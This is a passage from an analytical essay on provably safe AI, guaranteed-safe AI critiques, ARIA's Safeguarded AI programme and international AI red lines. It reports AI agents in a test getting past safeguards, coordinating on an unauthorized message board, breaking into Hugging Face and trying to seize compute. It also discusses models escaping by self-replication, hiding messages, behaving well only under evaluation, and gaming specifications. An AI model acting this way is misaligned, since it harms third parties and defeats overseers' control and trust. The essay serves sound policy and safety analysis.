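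Getting the algorithm out of the network is the hard part. A language model could write the code directly, or researchers could extract it through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that a system able to turn all its knowledge into code might already need to be as capable as the systems they want to make safe. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, presents a narrower version called "vericoding". A person writes the formal specification, an AI system writes both the program and the proof, and the person needs only a small proof checker.

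The hardware has to resist tampering too, or an attacker could remove the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors for temperature, pressure, electric fields and other signs of intrusion, and chips that erase their cryptographic keys when the sensors detect an attack. But an attacker who only wants to disable a machine can set off the sensors on purpose. Flaws may also be introduced at the factory. In one known attack, a tiny component hidden in a chip stores a little charge each time a rare instruction runs, and eventually opens a back door.

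Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in the subtitle of their paper. Part of the argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. Because computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI system may find. This is right in principle for a single computer, since checking every state would be a proof. But 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A system may therefore be safe even if nobody can ever find or check the proof, and failure to find one is not evidence of a flaw.

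Even so, compliant hardware would close one of the largest gaps in the self-replication example, where the proof covers four servers but not what a copy could do if it reached another computer. If other computers ran only software with a proof, an escaped copy without one could not run on them. Tegmark and Omohundro list rogue self-replication among the things that such hardware should prevent. Computers already in use would still run an escaped copy, so Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

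## Can such a guarantee be had for capable AI systems?

Most critics of guaranteed-safe AI accept that engineers can prove useful things about small, well-understood systems, but doubt that anyone can do the same for the systems that worry Russell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape and was offered co-authorship. In a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), he complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, and to current or near-future AI to show that it matters. Ammann, a contributing author of the 2024 paper, thinks the approach deserves serious investment but, despite the name "guaranteed safe", does not claim that it will definitely succeed or deal with every risk from AI.

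### A proof about a model

A proof of safety applies to a world model, which may differ from the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check its landing computer's design for errors under every permitted input. That check could not rule out a short circuit or a defective transistor, let alone guarantee a landing.

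Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. They add that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model merely makes those beliefs explicit. Their boldest reply is that an AI system could seize control only by carrying out complicated plans reliably, and if a system can do that, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible.

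The boldest reply is the weakest, because an AI system trying to escape needs a model that is accurate along only one route, while a verifier needs one that covers every route. The system's knowledge might also exist only as numbers in a network that nobody can interpret. The reply about beliefs is correct, but it shows only that other strategies share the problem, not that anyone can get the risk down to one in 100 million.

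Ammann answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. If a model states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, a proof that relies only on that limit holds whether the temperature turns out to be 12 or 49. Designers can make a model safer by widening its limits, but they can then prove less with it. A limit of 50 is useless, for example, if a machine fails at 45 degrees. Hatfield-Dodds finds it "risible" to claim that limits can be wide enough to be true and still narrow enough to be useful.

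He also argues that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee. This is a little unfair, because the guarantee holds only while the model's assumptions do, and the monitor checks those assumptions. But he has a point about the name. Another commenter, who works on guaranteed-safe AI, thinks "guaranteed" is a misnomer for an approach that combines imperfect layers of protection.

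The proof also has to be about the right system. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 thesis for the British research programme she now directs, Ammann acknowledges that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe it applies to the system they are dealing with. The buyer of a DNA synthesizer can't easily check that its circuits match the ones in the proof, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell which model is answering. This weakens the 2024 paper's suggestion that rival governments could rely on each other's proofs with minimal trust. A government could check a proof without trusting its author, but it might have to inspect its rival's data centers to confirm which system the proof covers.

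### People, cells and economies

Dalrymple and colleagues propose checking a system against everything a person might do. This works if the system can stay safe whatever the person does, but it can make the system less useful. Suppose a self-driving car takes a tenth of a second to react and then brakes at 7 meters per second squared. If a pedestrian might step out 5 meters ahead, the car must go no faster than about 28 kilometers per hour to be sure of stopping in time. If the distance is 2 meters, as it might be on a street lined with parked cars, the limit is about 17 kilometers per hour, roughly the speed of a bicycle.

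The method fails when the system's output is a message to a person. A reader could do something terrible after reading any message, so a verifier that allowed for every possible reaction would have to reject every message. To let some through, the designers would have to decide which reactions a message could plausibly cause, and for that they would need the model of human psychology they had hoped to do without.

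A commenter on Ammann's post, who had done part of a PhD on generating programs automatically, asked how anyone would build such a model, or write a specification that stops AI systems from exploiting human psychology. The commenter also asked what fraction of economically valuable work these systems could do if they were used only for tasks that can be formally checked.

Biology poses a different difficulty because so much of it is unknown. One example in the 2024 paper is an AI agent that verifies, for any given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He says the function of about 40 percent of human RNA is unknown.

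Omohundro replies in the comments that he and Tegmark never proposed a machine that decides which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the synthesizer makes nothing else. This is far more feasible, since a computer can compare a sequence with a list exactly. But it differs from the proposal in the 2024 paper, which Omohundro co-wrote. The board now has to make the difficult judgment of which sequences are safe, without a proof, and a researcher who wants to make a new sequence has to wait for its decision.

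The 2024 paper's most ambitious example is a "climate agent" that designs geoengineering schemes and verifies that they would stabilize the climate without damaging ecosystems. Ammann's 2026 thesis makes more modest claims about modeling the climate, epidemics and whole economies. She writes that researchers in these areas may have to shift the target of verification "from correctness to consistency". For instance, a checker might confirm that the heat leaving the ocean in one part of a climate model equals the heat entering the atmosphere in another, but not that the real climate works that way.

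### Defining harm

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that this is hard to specify, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but then someone has to find its beliefs inside the network.

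Another option is to measure something that usually accompanies harm, such as the number of users who report an injury. But a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. A capable system that searched for advice with few reported injuries might find advice that injures people who don't file reports.

The paper replies that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification of what the system should do, so the problem isn't unique to this one. That is fair, but a bad specification does more damage here because it produces a precise-looking number that people may trust. The paper also suggests that AI systems could propose specifications, criticize them, and find cases where two specifications conflict. The last idea is promising, since people can often judge a particular case without being able to define harm in general. But they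 would see only the cases where the two specifications conflict, so they would miss any error that both share.

Harm is difficult to specify even when everything involved is software. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but it is much harder to prove that the program never damages another system's memory. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an undiscovered flaw in a distant database server, so the verifier would need the code of every server the program could reach. Omohundro would instead build infrastructure that attackers provably can't subvert. This avoids defining every possible attack, but protects only the systems that someone has rebuilt.

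### Networks too large to verify

Engineers can prove some things about small neural networks directly. A common method is to calculate the range of values that each artificial neuron can take, but these ranges tend to become too wide to be useful. Suppose two neurons each copy the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only ranges doesn't record that the two copies are equal, so it calculates a range of −1 to 1. If this kind of overestimate doubled at every layer, it would grow about a billionfold over 30 layers. More refined methods track some relations between neurons, but they need more computation.

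Omohundro agrees that verifying the large networks behind language models this way probably isn't practical. He would instead apply the idea of proof-carrying code to the network's outputs, with a "gatekeeper" that lets a solution through only if the network supplies a valid proof with it.

For networks that control machines, Ammann's thesis describes another option, the neural certificate. The traditional version is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system, like the height of a marble in a bowl. If the controller's actions always lower the number, the system must settle down instead of running out of control. Finding such a function by hand may be hopeless for a complicated system, but engineers can train a second network to represent one, and checking a function is much easier than finding one.

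A third approach is Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace the network with ordinary code. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its algorithm as a Python program, and his team proved that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. He calls this a toy example. People could already define addition exactly, which nobody can do for most of what a language model has learned.

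### Birds, drugs and language models

Russell's story of the giant passenger birds is a good answer to anyone who thinks a safety rule must be unreasonable if the makers of language models can't meet it, but it doesn't settle what evidence the rule should require. Aviation suits Russell's argument better than medicine does, because engineers understand how airplanes work. Tegmark argues that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. Yet regulators approve drugs that nobody fully understands, based on trials on samples of patients and without any proof about the human body.

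A language model could probably meet a standard like that for ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a contract. Trials would be much less informative about deliberate misuse or a model that can recognize a test. In a drug trial, patients don't usually try to make the drug fail, and the drug doesn't act differently because it is being tested. The case for demanding proof is therefore strongest for harms that trials can't measure, which the bird story doesn't distinguish from other harms.

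The story also leaves out the option of checking a system's outputs before they take effect. A language model that nobody understands can still comply if a verifier can check its outputs, and whether this is possible depends on the task.

| Task for a language model | What a verifier could check | What people still have to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a program from C to Rust | The new program does what the old one did and has none of the listed security flaws | The list of flaws, and which inputs can occur |
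| Order DNA from a synthesizer | The sequence is on an approved list | The list |
| Adjust a power grid | Every command keeps the modeled grid within its limits | The model and the limits |
| Advise a patient | Little, beyond fixed rules such as maximum doses | Human biology, the patient's reaction and the definition of harm |

The first task comes from the 2024 paper and suits language models particularly well because the old program serves as most of the specification. If the old program has a logical mistake, the new one will provably have it too. The paper also gives the example of a medical adviser with a model of the human body as its world model, but this faces all the difficulties with both biology and people. Language models could comply for a useful range of narrow tasks, but nobody has a convincing way to produce the guarantee for open-ended conversation, which is what made them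 popular.

### Would unsafe systems win?

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but thinks doing this instead of building generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of safety to fall over time. A developer who relies on tests has to repeat them for every new model, whereas a specification and a method of verification can be reused with little extra work. A gatekeeper in particular has this advantage if it checks actions without regard to which network proposed them, because the developer can then replace the network without proving anything again.

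The gatekeeper also blocks tasks it can't check, and reusing it doesn't reduce this drawback. Customers can take those tasks to a company without a gatekeeper. Omohundro argues that an AI system that accepts only formally stated problems, and returns solutions with proofs, could solve any problem people want solved. But someone who wants help with a difficult letter to her landlord would first have to state formally what makes a letter good.

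A country's law could keep unverified competitors out of its own market, but not out of other countries' markets. Omohundro also worries that models small enough to run on a phone may become powerful enough to do harm, which would make controls on large data centers insufficient.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed-safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that the 2024 paper was less than a year old and that projects funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) would provide tests. The largest effort is ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and should finish at the end of 2027.

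The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers. One part would develop tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, another would train AI systems to use the tools, and a third would apply them to physical systems such as power grids and supply chains.

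The second part ended before work on it had properly begun. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview, Dalrymple said that the last four or five leading AI models had all exceeded his expectations. He now expected commercial developers to produce many of the capabilities he needed anyway. Applications for the next funding round were about to close, and he thought the programme would probably select nobody, so ARIA cancelled the round and moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

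ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. *Safeguarded AI*, the agency's programme page, explains that the project had aimed to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. Progress had since disproved "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available" ("dual-use" means useful for both good and harm). This bears on the worry about competition, because companies had not waited for the safer method. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient.

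The original programme would have provided guarantees about what an AI system does, whereas the new one mostly uses AI systems to produce guarantees for other things, such as firewalls and hardware. Firewalls and hardware with such guarantees could limit the damage from a dangerous AI system, but they wouldn't show that the system itself is safe.

There is good evidence that verified software can resist attack. In HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defense research agency DARPA, testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, and verified components such as the seL4 microkernel withstood them. In late 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections now used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In its 2026 call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA invited some teams to build verified components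 and others to attack them. This is a sensible way to look for mistakes in the assumptions as well as the code.

Results on physical systems are at an earlier stage. The team that ARIA highlights interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. It is working with companies to build and test AI systems for these uses. This is useful groundwork, but it doesn't yet show that anyone can justify a bound on the risk of an AI system in ordinary commercial use.

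Dalrymple has since handed the programme to Ammann and become its technical adviser. According to *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he once described himself as "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys" but has turned to a different approach, which involves moral realism and coalitions of aligned AI systems. He had come to believe, according to *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, that some language models are already aligned enough that they are more likely than not to stay aligned as they improve. His change of mind doesn't refute any argument in the 2024 paper, but he, its lead author, now has much more hope than Russell for language models that come without a guarantee.

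### Proofs written by machines

The rapid AI progress that upset ARIA's plans has helped the verifier more than anything else. AI systems can now write many of the formal proofs that used to require scarce specialists. Ammann cites a November 2025 paper in *Nature* on AI that reasons formally at the level of the mathematical olympiad. The programme's tools are meant for many AI agents searching for proofs in parallel.

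Dalrymple pointed out in the 2025 interview that writing proofs is also a good way to train AI systems. A model trained to write programs that pass tests can learn to cheat on the tests, whereas a proof has to cover every case. But a model can still exploit a bad specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it for every input, and the proof is very short. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

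Mistakes in the world model can be worse, because in ordinary logic contradictory assumptions imply everything. Suppose one part of a model states that a cable carries at most 10 megabytes a day and another states that a 500-gigabyte backup crosses it every night. It is then possible to prove both that an AI agent on that network never escapes and that it always does. A human mathematician might never notice the contradiction, but an automated search that accepts any valid proof could easily find and use it. Engineers can use the same tools to look for contradictions by trying to prove something obviously false and treating success as a warning.

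Proof search can't establish whether consistent assumptions are true. Ammann writes that as it improves, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and part of the programme is to develop ways for people to write and audit them. Some of the knowledge they require will have to come from experiments, since a proof can't reveal what an unfamiliar piece of RNA does in a human cell. If a project used to spend a year on proofs and six months on the specification and world model, even instant proofs would make it only three times as fast.

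## Have governments and companies taken up the red lines?

In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met in New York, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organizations asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI. Their statement, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asks for "clear and verifiable" lines and for an agreement that is in operation, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. iHLS's *Global Initiative Calls for International Agreement on AI ‘Red Lines’ by 2026* names Russell's Berkeley center, CHAI, as a third coordinator at the launch.

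Russell signed, along with Bengio, Hinton, Yao and Tegmark. By July 2026 the campaign counted over 300 prominent signatories, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Some signatories, such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, work at leading AI companies but signed as individuals. The list of organizations includes the Chinese developer Z.ai but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

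The call includes no specific red lines. The campaign's website gives examples of limits on uses, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and on behaviors, such as forbidding systems that can copy themselves without authorization. The organizers endorse none of these examples and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. This made the call easier to sign. Marcus signed even though he couldn't fully endorse the word "soon" and disagreed about what current models are doing.

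The call is also vague about the evidence required, which matters most to Russell. The website suggests that national regulators could license and audit advanced systems, and that an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could check compliance. A regulator could require a proof before granting a license, or accept a set of tests. Russell reads the call strictly. He told The Verge, for its report on the launch, *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*, that companies can comply by not building artificial general intelligence until they know how to make it safe.

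The organizers hoped that governments would endorse some first lines at an AI summit in India in February 2026 and define them more precisely at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. A UN resolution or a joint statement by willing countries would then invite or launch treaty negotiations by the end of the year. Even if everything had gone to plan, negotiations would only have been starting at the call's deadline for having an agreement in operation.

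In its account of its first ten months, the campaign describes six workshops and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but does not report that any government adopted a red line as a result. It counts US Vice President JD Vance among the leaders who have "voiced support for binding international guardrails", which seems to conflict with his own government's position. According to Fast Company (2025), the Trump administration rejected a legally binding global oversight body the same month the call came out, and preferred voluntary frameworks.

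### Seventy-six experts try to draw the lines

The Future Society made the most detailed attempt to define the missing red lines. In December 2025 it held a closed session in London with 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from governments, AI safety institutes and leading AI companies. Its report, published in February 2026, sorts their proposals into seven areas: manipulation and children's safety, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons, and human rights. The proposals had notable support but no consensus among the participants.

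Drafting a red line on manipulation, for example, was hard. One proposal would keep a system off the market if it can shift beliefs or create romantic attachments at a scale that threatens the autonomy of a large proportion of its users. The participants could not agree on what counts as "material" manipulation or how to prove that a system had caused psychological harm. They suggested measuring a system's effect with uplift studies, which compare what people achieve alone, what they achieve with AI, and what the AI achieves by itself. If campaigners persuaded 5 percent of voters on their own and 15 percent with a chatbot's help, the study would measure the difference fairly well, but somebody would still have to decide whether ten percentage points is too much.

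For loss of control, the participants discussed banning systems that update their own weights in real time without human involvement. The rule is fairly clear, since engineers can check whether a deployed model's weights have changed. But participants pointed out that any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary, because AI systems already help to train other AI systems. A system could write most of its successor's training code and still comply, because its own weights would stay the same.

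The report lists two red lines under cyberattacks. One would ban models that can hide secret messages in ordinary-looking output, and the other would keep models away from sensitive data and infrastructure until they have passed a security audit. Neither forbids an AI system to break into a computer. Under loss of control, the report proposes denying advanced models access to the machines they run on and to large financial or cloud services. An auditor can check limits on access more easily than a rule about behavior, because an auditor can inspect a list of permissions. But these limits are no substitute for a behavioral red line. Participants warned that a capable model might find a back door or persuade a person to act on its behalf.

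On enforcement, there was strong consensus that independent evaluators should have to examine a model before its release. Under one proposal, governments would set acceptable levels of risk and license private certifiers to check that developers meet them. A developer that failed could lose its license to operate. This is close to what Russell wants, except that the certifiers would evaluate the system instead of checking a proof. The report notes that a system might behave well under evaluation while pursuing other goals.

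The participants broadly preferred small steps to an ambitious treaty. Governments could, for instance, write red lines into their purchasing contracts or adapt model laws to local conditions. For biological and chemical weapons, several participants wanted courts to apply the existing conventions to AI because they feared new negotiations would produce weaker rules.

### Russell's own association

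Russell has meanwhile helped build an organization that presses for the stricter version, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). According to CDAC Network, an IASEAI affiliate, the association grew out of a steering committee that Russell chaired from May 2024, after the Bletchley summit. It became a nonprofit that November. Its first conference, in Paris in February 2025, ended with a ten-point call to action, according to the Center for AI Policy.

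The association set out its policy priorities for the year in a January 2026 webinar, according to an unofficial summary by Stellar Moments. One priority is behavioral red lines, such as bans on self-replication, impersonation and advice on biological weapons, with developers required to prove compliance before deployment. The others are a right to know whether one is talking to a machine, privacy for conversations with AI, limits on autonomous weapons, and rules against making children emotionally dependent on AI systems. On weapons, the association is considering a binding principle for its own members, which it could adopt without government action, similar to the American Medical Association's rule that doctors must not take part in executions.

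Russell also argued in the webinar for making developers legally liable for harm, using Boeing's 737 Max 8 as his example. By his account, Boeing bypassed proper certification, two crashes killed 346 people, and the affair cost about $80 billion. If AI companies faced losses like that, they would need insurance, and insurers would demand safety measures. Liability has the advantage of not requiring prior agreement on a list of red lines. But it works through payments after the harm is done, so it is poorly suited to the catastrophes that worry Russell most. A company couldn't compensate anyone for human extinction, and a company that expected a much smaller disaster to bankrupt it would have little added financial reason to prevent a larger one.

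IASEAI relies on volunteers and takes no corporate gifts. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) announces a $1.95 million grant, which is a lot for a volunteer organization but very little compared with the lobbying budgets Russell expects companies to have.

### Bans on uses and thresholds for abilities

The supporters of the Global Call say that governments and companies already have rules and agreements to build on. The EU's AI Act bans some applications of AI. All 193 members of UNESCO have adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance with AI. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. These all limit what people and institutions may do with AI, so a developer can comply with all of them without knowing whether its model would ever break into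 a computer.

Company policies come closer to red lines, because they concern the model itself. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Under the resulting frameworks, a company tests whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, and has to add safeguards if it does. The campaign's website presents this as an early form of behavioral red line, and cites OpenAI's rule that it will halt development of a model with critical cyberattack abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards.

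A threshold of this kind lets a company proceed once it decides that its safeguards are good enough. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level, and began to release it within days. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. That may well have been a reasonable precaution, but OpenAI only had to show that it had made Astra less likely to attack a computer without permission, not that Astra would never do so.

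The companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An external auditor is an improvement on self-assessment. But the accord is voluntary, and confirming that a company follows its own procedures does not establish what its models will do.

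| Measure | What it limits | Who decides whether a system complies | Proof before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's bans | Uses of AI | Regulators and courts, usually after the fact | Not required |
| Company frameworks | Dangerous abilities without safeguards | The company | Not required |
| White House accord | Weak internal controls | The company and its auditor | Not required |
| Russell's proposal | Behavior of the system | A regulator | Required |

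### Agents that broke in

Russell has included breaking into other computers in his list of red lines since his Senate testimony of July 2023. Three years later, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing got past their safeguards and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had coordinated through an unauthorized message board, according to a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Russell told NDTV that they also stole information and tried to take over OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

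A motive like that makes no difference to a behavioral red line. The agents entered computers without permission, which is about as clear a violation as one could expect. The case also shows that the line is worth having. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so a rule about how people use AI would hardly have applied.

The usual enforcement procedure, in which a developer proves compliance before releasing a system, would have come too late here because these agents did the damage during a test. Russell seems to have drawn the same conclusion. In the NDTV interview he wanted "cast-iron guarantees" that a system people could lose control of cannot be built, let alone deployed. A law could do this by requiring proof before training, but a developer can hardly prove much about a neural network that doesn't exist yet. A more practical rule might require proof about the test environment,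 for example that no program running inside it can reach an outside computer. That would be much easier than proving something about the agents.

OpenAI itself chose most of the consequences of the break-in. Axios reported in August that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September, according to Axios. OpenAI then scrapped the planned release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* attributes this to tests showing that the model was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell commented. Under the scheme he proposed in 2023, a company whose system crossed a red line would have had to withdraw it and might have paid a fine. OpenAI was free to release the model anyway, and another company with the same test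 results would be too.

Wiener and two other state legislators, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, also responded. They wrote what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI. In a letter dated September 3, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published, they called the reports of agents hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software a "warning shot". They called on AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, under an agreement that independent parties would verify. Their laws presumably can't impose such an agreement, since they are asking companies to enter one voluntarily.

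### A barrier across the track

Nine days after that letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk said he agreed.

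Russell welcomed the support but thought that slowing down was the wrong way to think about the problem. He told NDTV that Amodei was like a driver who had been heading towards a cliff at 60 miles an hour and now suggested 40. Russell thought the right question was what conditions an AI system must meet before release. He compared these conditions to a barrier across a racetrack, rather than to marshals waving flags to slow the cars. Developers could pass only after demonstrating that their system is safe, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. He added that Amodei was really asking for such a barrier too in his essay.

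That is a generous reading of the one step Anthropic took on its own. Evaluators inside a company may notice problems early, but they are more like the marshals unless they or a regulator can stop a release.

Russell's comparison also understates the value of time. A car that would reach the cliff in three years at 60 miles an hour would take four and a half at 40. Researchers might use the extra eighteen months to work out what a developer should have to prove, and how. The state legislators' proposal would slow development until a condition is met, but that condition, "until safety research catches up", is much vaguer than a red line.

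A barrier has a clear advantage over a promise to slow down because it applies to everyone at once. Fortune (2026) reports Russell's view that the head of every major AI company wants to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief executive. With a law, that decision would no longer be theirs. In November, Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct* quoted him as saying that safety rules would effectively let everyone catch up with the leaders on capabilities. This might appeal to governments and companies that are behind, but it gives the leaders a reason to oppose the rules. And if no developer can meet the condition, which is quite possible for general-purpose language models, the barrier would block all of them.

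Some people would also evade the red lines. In *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview published by ERR Novaator the same month, Russell said that models anyone can download may be so capable within a year that releasing them would be like handing weapons to billions of people. He again proposed building locks into computer chips.

### The case against binding limits

The most important opponent is the US government. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Trump, in his speech to the assembly in September 2026, ruled out American support for international control of AI, which he called a "globalist scheme". He wanted to encourage the technology while watching it closely, and to keep America's lead. The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued to the Security Council that governments should develop their own expertise and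 institutions and limit international cooperation to sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also disagreed with the calls to slow down.

The case for this position is serious. A country that accepts a binding limit falls behind if its rival cheats, and software is much easier to hide than missiles. Strict limits also delay useful applications. The experts in London expected governments to cite national security and the race with China as reasons for exemptions.

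Russell replies that losing control of an AI system would endanger every country, including the one that built it, so each has a selfish reason to accept minimum standards. He points to the international ban on CFCs, the refrigeration gases that were destroying the ozone layer. According to Stellar Moments, he also thinks the argument about China is misplaced because China may have the strictest AI regulation in the world.

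His reply works best for behavior that no government could want, such as an AI system escaping everyone's control. It works less well for hacking, since a government may want AI that can break into its enemies' computers. The CFC ban was also an easier case, because manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, whereas companies that sell language models don't yet have a provably safe product to sell instead.

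Alternatively, other countries could go first. In Paris in February 2026, Russell said that "middle powers" were open to regulating AI more strictly than the United States and China, The Straits Times reported. The Global Call's organizers mention the 1997 treaty against landmines, which smaller countries concluded without the largest military powers. But a country can stop using landmines by itself, while most middle powers have no leading AI developer to regulate. They could keep unproven systems out of their markets, which would matter a good deal if the European Union did it, but they couldn't prevent an accident in a Californian data center.

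The negotiations on autonomous weapons, which concern a use red line, suggest that the international route can be slow. Most countries support work towards a treaty. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening negotiations on rules at a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the outcome. Tegmark complained that governments had settled for just talking "for the 14th year".

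Support for some kind of limit on AI has grown within the UN. Its human rights chief, Volker Türk, called in September for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). At the Security Council, Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and international reporting of serious incidents. The UN's new scientific panel had published its first preliminary report in July, which dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) describes as an assessment of opportunities and risks, including the risk that a superintelligent system could become difficult to control.

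None of this had produced the agreement proposed in the Global Call. On November 24, 2026, five weeks before the campaign's deadline, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported a new appeal from Secretary-General António Guterres. His one-year timetable ends almost eleven months after that deadline, and he leaves office at the end of December 2026.

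## Where is uncertainty about human objectives in the new proposals?

Russell proposed machines that would be unsure what people want and would learn it by watching and asking. Dalrymple and colleagues give this idea one paragraph in their 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI. They list CIRL, the first formal version of the assistance game, as one of several ways to obtain a safety specification. A verifier would check the machine against some property of the game, and they think the natural one is that the machine is provably beneficial to the person, which was Russell's goal from the start.

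The paper's definition of a guaranteed safe AI system also allows for uncertainty. Because good specifications are hard to write, developers may supply several of them, or a probability distribution over them. Suppose a hospital robot must not disturb patients at night (an invented example). Its developers think it 70 percent likely that the rule is only about noise and 30 percent likely that it covers light as well. A planned route has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking the rule on the first reading and a 20 percent chance on the second. If the limit is 10 percent, the route passes when the verifier uses the weighted average, which is about 6 percent, but fails when the route has to stay within the limit on both readings.

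Uncertainty has a much smaller role here than in the assistance game, where it was part of the machine and gave it a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off. In the new proposals, uncertainty is an optional input to the verifier. The machine can be a neural network that represents no uncertainty about anyone's wishes, and the developer can choose a single fixed specification instead of a distribution over specifications. The verifier may also finish its work before release, in which case nothing the user does later can change the distribution. A verifier that uses the average might then as well have one specification, as Russell had argued about objectives.

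CIRL is also hard to combine with the paper's plan to list everything people might do without saying how likely each action is. A machine in an assistance game learns what a person wants from the actions she picks, so it needs an estimate of how likely she is to pick each action given what she wants. If its model allows every action regardless of what she wants, it learns nothing from watching her. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a CIRL specification may need assumptions about how people's behavior relates to their preferences, in which case any guarantee would depend on those psychological assumptions.

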